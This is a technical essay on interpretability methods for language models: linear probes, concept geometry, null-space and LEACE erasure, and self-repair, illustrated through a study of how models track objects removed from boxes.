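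In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), restates this as a claim that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, counting each sign of a neuron's activation as a pole. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative therefore has two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean, between 80% and 90% of neurons have two clean poles, but the jobs of those two poles may be unrelated. The figure therefore supports treating a direction and its reverse separately, but it doesn't show how often their jobs are opposites.

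*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds many directions with only one meaningful end. It lists the tokens that a direction in a model's weights makes most and least likely. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one neuron promotes several forms of the word "truth", but its reverse promotes fragments such as "oby" and "imore" along with "Tell". Most of the directions that worked against the model's verdict on a statement had a clear word for truth or falsity at one end and fragments rather than the opposite word at the other. The search kept a direction if it promoted or suppressed relevant words, so a direction needed only one meaningful end to be included.

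Sparse autoencoders usually allow only positive feature activations, so on a signed axis they would need one feature for present and another, in the opposite direction, for removed. In the marker layout, an autoencoder could describe a removed object with two features, the shared part and the marker, each with an activation of 1, or with a single feature along the diagonal, with an activation of 1.41. A penalty on the sum of the activations favours the single feature. If the autoencoder uses that feature and the never-present state is its zero point, the directions for present and removed would have a cosine of 0.71, the same as the shifts themselves. Allowing negative activations would save a feature on a signed axis, but it could also force two unrelated concepts to share one.

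Adding signals together is another way to tell one concept from two. Suppose a text puts the candle into Box 2 and later removes it, and some activation adds up the signals from both phrases. On a signed axis they cancel, +1 − 1 = 0, so the sum can't distinguish a removed candle from one that was never there. In the marker layout they add up to (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), and with separate directions to (1, 1), so a trace of the history remains. A signed axis would suit a model that needs only the current contents, because the sum is right after any sequence of putting in and taking out.

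### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts have an order that doesn't fit on a line. The days of the week repeat, so a circle is a natural layout for them. Seven points spaced evenly around a circle need only two dimensions. A linear probe with seven classes can identify every day in this layout because each point is a corner of the polygon the points form.

On this circle, Monday is 154 degrees from both Thursday and Friday, which gives a cosine of −0.90. By symmetry, the probe's class vectors have the same cosines. The reverse of Monday's direction points halfway between Thursday and Friday, so it corresponds to no day. Someone who compared only Monday and Thursday could mistake them for opposites.

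Categories without any order, such as kinds of animal, form a simplex if every member is equally different from every other. Seven such categories need six dimensions, while seven values on a circle need only two. With three values, both arrangements give the same triangle, so three states are too few to show whether a model puts them in a cycle or treats them as unrelated categories.

Circles appear in models trained on arithmetic with remainders, where addition becomes rotation. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small model on division with remainders, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model got about 95% of new problems right, but a linear probe was right on only about 20%, and the activations didn't form a circle. In the runs where a circle did appear, the linear probe succeeded. A failed linear probe therefore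 doesn't mean the model lacks the information.

Saurez and colleagues also distinguish features that occupy a fixed subspace in every context from the special case where that subspace is a single direction. They prove that a feature read through a linear layer must have a fixed subspace. They construct this subspace from the weights of the layer that reads the feature, so the result describes reading directions and does not establish how many encoding directions the model uses.

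A concept may also take up several dimensions because it has parts. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes work on vision models in which a rabbit corresponds to a few dimensions, with the ears and face in different places. Such parts can be hard to see if every probe finds one clean direction, as Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained 729 probes on a Sudoku-solving model, one for each cell and digit, to predict whether the digit could still go in the cell. The probes were perfect in the middle layers, which might suggest 729 separate features.

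The vectors were related, however. For the same digit, the vectors for two cells that shared a row, column or box had an average cosine of about 0.33. The average was about 0.65 for cells that shared two of these, and the vectors for cells that shared none were nearly perpendicular. These values are almost exactly what we would expect if each vector were the sum of three perpendicular parts of equal length, for the cell's row, column and box. Sharing one part would give a cosine of 1/3, and sharing two would give 2/3. Probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit were also perfect, and there are only 243 of them.

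The same comparison could show whether "removed" is a single concept across the 700 object-box pairs. Suppose each removal shifts the activation by the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one for removal, one for the object and one for the box. The shifts for "candle removed from Box 2" and "spoon removed from Box 1" would have a cosine of 0.33, and the shifts for removing the candle from two different boxes would have a cosine of 0.67. If the model encoded each removal separately, both cosines would be near 0, and there would be no general direction for removal that could be the opposite of presence.

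## Whether the model uses the geometry a probe finds

Training a probe finds the weights that best read a concept from an activation. The model's later layers read the same activation with their own weights, which may not respond to the probe's direction at all. For example, if a concept raises one number in the activation and lowers another by the same amount, a probe can read the concept from their difference, but a later layer that uses only their sum can't detect it.

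Researchers test whether a model uses the geometry a probe finds by changing the activation and running the rest of the model. The results vary. Erasing discs from Othello-GPT's activations changed its predicted moves as intended, while steering a model towards "behind" nearly always failed.

### Readable information that goes unused

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical information from BERT's last layer and checked whether the model could still predict words. A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing information about 12 coarse part-of-speech tags cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six grammatical properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated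 with how much erasing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy, although six points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, but erasing the directions the probes used had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the depth and distance directions help direct attention, so the models may use them in a way the erasure didn't reveal.

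Probes can also miss information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing the activations of object tokens in the middle layers changed the model's count, although probes could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the same tokens, but replacing their activations no longer changed the model's count.

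A probe's weights alone don't show which parts of its direction the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

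Removing 16 features in the overlap changed the model's answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The shared features' larger effect on the answers is expected, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for that effect. But the experiment shows that a feature can contribute heavily to a probe's score and have little influence on the model.

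### Erasing what a probe reads

A linear probe can't detect any change to an activation that is perpendicular to all its class vectors. The set of these undetectable directions is called the null space of the probe's weights. To erase what the probe reads, a researcher projects the activation onto the null space:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as the class vectors. If we add a third axis to the three-state example and the maximum-margin probe ignores it, the class vectors are (0.125, 1, 0) for present, (0.125, −1, 0) for removed and (−0.25, 0, 0) for never present. These vectors span the first two axes, so the projection turns (4, −0.5, 3), an activation from the removed state, into (0, 0, 3). After the projection, only the biases affect the scores, so the probe gives the same answer for every activation.

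This projection erases the contrast between present and removed, along with axis 1, which encodes whether the phrase mentions the object and the box. To erase only the contrast, a researcher would project out the difference between the present and removed class vectors, (0, 2, 0), which keeps axis 1.

### Different results at the object and the box number

Tang and colleagues applied the null-space projection to the phrase that describes an operation, one layer at a time, and let the model complete the text. For each operation, they used 100 texts that the model had answered correctly before the intervention. After a removal, they counted the intervention as a success if the removed object reappeared in the answer and the box's other objects were still listed. After a "put", they counted it as a success if the added object disappeared from the answer and the original contents were still listed.

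| Signal erased | At the object token | At the box number |
|---|---|---|
| removed | the object comes back (early layers) | no effect on the object |
| present | works partly | the object disappears (a few early layers) |

Erasing at the box number never made the model name the removed object again, even though the probes are more accurate there. The results for moves combined the two patterns. Erasing at the object token made the model name the object in the box it had left, and erasing at the new box's number made the model stop naming it in the new box. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results to CodeLlama-13B.

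When Tang and colleagues erased the present signal at the object token, the model often stopped naming the box's original object as well as the added one. In about 80% of these errors, it named an object mentioned next to the added one in the text. It usually still named the right number of objects, so it may track the number of objects separately from their identities.

The published geometry of the box-number probes therefore includes a class vector for a removal signal that apparently had no effect on the answer. The opposed class vector belongs to the present signal, which the model does use at that token.

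Tang and colleagues also tried reversing the removal signal at the box number and strengthening the present signal, but neither restored the object to the model's answer. If the model used present and removed as opposite ends of one axis, moving the activation from one end to the other should have changed the answer. The test isn't conclusive, because the removal signal at the object token remained and could have kept suppressing the object, but the opposed vectors haven't yet been shown to have opposite effects on the model.

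### Removal from every box

In "Remove the jar from Box 2", a signal at "jar" can't specify the box unless the model has already retrieved the jar's location, and the earlier probes found no sign that it had. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model marks the object as removed and then suppresses it in answers about any box, which they call global removal.

They found further evidence in the scores the model gives to possible next words. They compared texts with and without a removal phrase and measured how the score of each object changed. Adding the phrase raised the scores of most objects, but raised those of removed objects much less, so the removed objects fell behind the others in the ranking. The effect was smaller when the removal was from a different box than the one in the question. Most other models they tested showed the same pattern, including some with no special training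 on code.

Global removal gives correct answers in the original task because each object exists only once. If the jar leaves Box 2 and nothing puts it elsewhere, it isn't in any box. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted failures in three situations that the original texts don't contain:

- The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. The model should still name it for Box 3.
- Both Box 0 and Box 3 contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. The model should still name the other.
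- The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. The model should name it for Box 0.

They generated 300 texts for each situation and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out. For these failures, they then erased the removal signal at the object token and counted how often the object came back, using the best single layer:

| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Restored, CodeLlama-13B | Restored, Llama-3.1-70B |
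|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from a box it wasn't in | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Removed, then put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first situation is a slightly unfair test because the instruction contradicts the rest of the text. A reader might reasonably assume the writer confused the box numbers and meant to remove the hat. The situation with the two pills is a better test because its text is consistent, and both models still failed it often.

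The prediction didn't hold for Llama when a removed object returned. The model left the object out in only 1% of the 300 texts, so the 50% repair rate is based on about three cases. Llama can evidently override an earlier removal, but CodeLlama often can't, and erasing the removal signal restored the object in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that these texts also require the model to put the operations in order, and erasing one signal can't help it do that.

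CodeLlama often gives incomplete answers, so some of the omissions may have nothing to do with removal. In the first situation, 84% of texts failed, and erasing the removal signal restored the object in 66% of those, or about 55% of all texts. The removal signal likely caused the omission in at least those cases, though the figure is slightly too high because the best layer was chosen after the results were known.

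The repair also requires knowing in advance which removals to cancel, because applying it to an ordinary removal makes the model name an object that is no longer in the box. Another useful test would be to reword the instruction as "From Box 2, remove the jar", so that the model reads the box number before it reaches "jar". If the failures became rarer, word order would be part of the explanation.

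### When a new probe still works

The probe that defined an erasure always fails on the erased activations, but a new probe may still find the information along other directions. Researchers therefore distinguish a frozen probe, trained before the erasure, from a retrained probe, trained on the erased activations.

An example from Haufe and colleagues shows how far the best direction for reading a class can differ from the direction that encodes it. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), but the best reading direction is (1, 2) because it cancels noise. Projecting out that direction moves the averages to (1.2, −0.6) and (−1.2, 0.6), which are still 2.68 apart, compared with 3 before. If the classes are equally common and the noise is Gaussian, the frozen probe's accuracy falls from 99% to 50%, but a retrained probe reaches 90%. Projecting out the encoding direction, (1, 0), would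 have removed all the information about the class.

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made this comparison for language. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same mathematics problems in 11 languages. From the average activation for each language, they calculated up to ten directions that distinguish the languages, and then projected these out. A probe had to identify the language of new problems, with chance at about 9%:

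| Model | Frozen probe, language directions erased | Frozen probe, main directions of variation erased | Frozen probe, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 19% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 34% | 29% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 95% | 99% | 100% |

Retrained probes stayed above 99.7% in every test, including those that erased 100 directions found by a second method. The fitted subspace therefore contained directions that the original probe relied on in three of the models, but it didn't contain all the information about language.

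Punglia and colleagues found the directions in the middle column without language labels, by looking for the largest variation in the activations. Erasing them disrupted the frozen probes about as much as erasing the language directions did. Erasing ten random directions had no effect because they carry so little of the activations' variation. A larger effect than a random control therefore doesn't show that a subspace is specific to language.

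Punglia and colleagues calculated the directions from one set of problems, MATH, and tested the probes on another, MGSM. The result is best understood as a failure to transfer, because the subspace that separates languages in MATH misses some of what separates them in MGSM. This is compatible with *LEACE*, which proves that removing all differences between class averages prevents a linear probe from distinguishing the classes. Ten directions are enough to contain all the differences between 11 averages, but the theorem guarantees erasure only on the data that supplied those averages.

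The box study builds its subspaces from the weights of probes trained on one kind of text, so they describe directions that were sufficient for reading the labels in that text. Calling one of them "the removal subspace" assumes that nothing outside it carries the signal, and checking this requires retraining a probe.

Even a retrained linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear probe detects. In networks that had learned to suppress a feature, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found that linear probes were near chance, while a probe made of decision trees still had an AUROC of about 0.72, down from 0.93 before suppression. The remaining information was fragile, since adding a little noise reduced the AUROC to about 0.50. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a method that shrinks directions without deleting them, and found that newly trained probes were as accurate afterwards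 as before.

### Damage to other information

If erasing a concept changes the model's output, the cause may be other information that the erasure removed. Elazar and colleagues introduced a control that removes the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated some of their experiments with this control. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any erasure:

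| Information erased | Method | Projections | Accuracy | Accuracy with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relations | iterative | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| grammatical relations | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| fine part-of-speech tags | iterative | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| fine part-of-speech tags | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| coarse part-of-speech tags | iterative | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
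| coarse part-of-speech tags | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Iterative nullspace projection did less damage than removing random directions in two of the three cases, so the collapse in accuracy was not evidence that the model uses the erased information. LEACE caused much smaller losses, but they were always larger than those from the random control.

In another control, researchers append the correct value of the erased label to each activation and retrain the final step of the model to use it. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the drop in accuracy. After LEACE, accuracy recovered to nearly 97% for all three kinds of information. This is higher than the original 94.1%, so the retraining itself must add some accuracy, and the control may be too lenient.

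A higher score can also be misleading. Punglia and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with part of the language subspace erased in its middle layers and amplified in later ones. The best setting for mathematics raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the requested language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Replacing the worked examples in the prompt with Chinese ones, without editing the activations, raised accuracy by a similar amount and reduced the share of answers in the requested language even more.

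In the box study, one three-class probe spans at most three of CodeLlama's 5,120 dimensions, and the intervention had to leave the other objects in the answer. Both facts are evidence against general damage, but more specific damage could produce the same result. To separate "removed" from "never present", the probe for the jar has to detect that the phrase mentions a jar. Projecting out all three class vectors may therefore erase the jar's identity at that token. The model would then no longer connect the removal with the jar, and the jar would return to the answer even if its removed state had no direction of its own.

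Projecting out only the difference between the class vectors for present and removed would test this explanation. Tang and colleagues report neither that test nor a control with random directions, so the evidence that something at the object token matters is stronger than the evidence that the erased signal was specifically about removal.

### Signals that come back

When erasure has no effect, the model may have restored the signal in a later layer. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. The later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points after erasure in any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 after erasure in the upper layers.

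Models can also compensate for disabled parts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer can cause another to take over some of its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) confirmed this for individual attention heads in models of several sizes, but the compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. The effect of an intervention can therefore understate how much the model normally relies on a signal.

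Erasing the concept at every layer prevents later layers from restoring it in linear form. LEACE does this one layer at a time, calculating each erasure from activations that already reflect the earlier erasures. For LLaMA-13B, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.66.

The model could easily restore the signal at the box number, because attention can copy it again from "Remove" or "jar" after the erasure. Tang and colleagues therefore also erased the signal over many layers at once, from the first layer up to a chosen one and from a chosen layer to the last. The removed object still didn't reappear.

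Switching a concept to a different value can be more reliable than erasing it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, changed whether BERT's final layer encoded a singular or plural subject, and checked the result with separately trained probes. Switching the value scored 1.00 for completeness, where 1 means the probes found exactly the intended change. Erasing it with nearly the same classifiers scored 0.33. They suggest that erasure may produce activations unlike any the model normally encounters, since an English noun must be singular or plural. The attempts to reverse the removal signal at the box number were also switches, and they failed too.

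These checks all used the same probes' weights, so they could miss a removal signal that the model uses along another direction. Retraining a probe at the box number would show whether any linear signal survived. But the method worked for the present signal at the same token, which is good evidence that it can work there, especially as projecting out all three class vectors erases both signals.

The box-number signal may still have a small effect. Removed objects fell further in the ranking when they had been removed from the box in the question than when they had been removed from another box, so the model must use some information about which box the object left. Checking only whether the object appears in the answer could miss such a small effect. Measuring how the object's score changes after erasure at the box number would be more sensitive.
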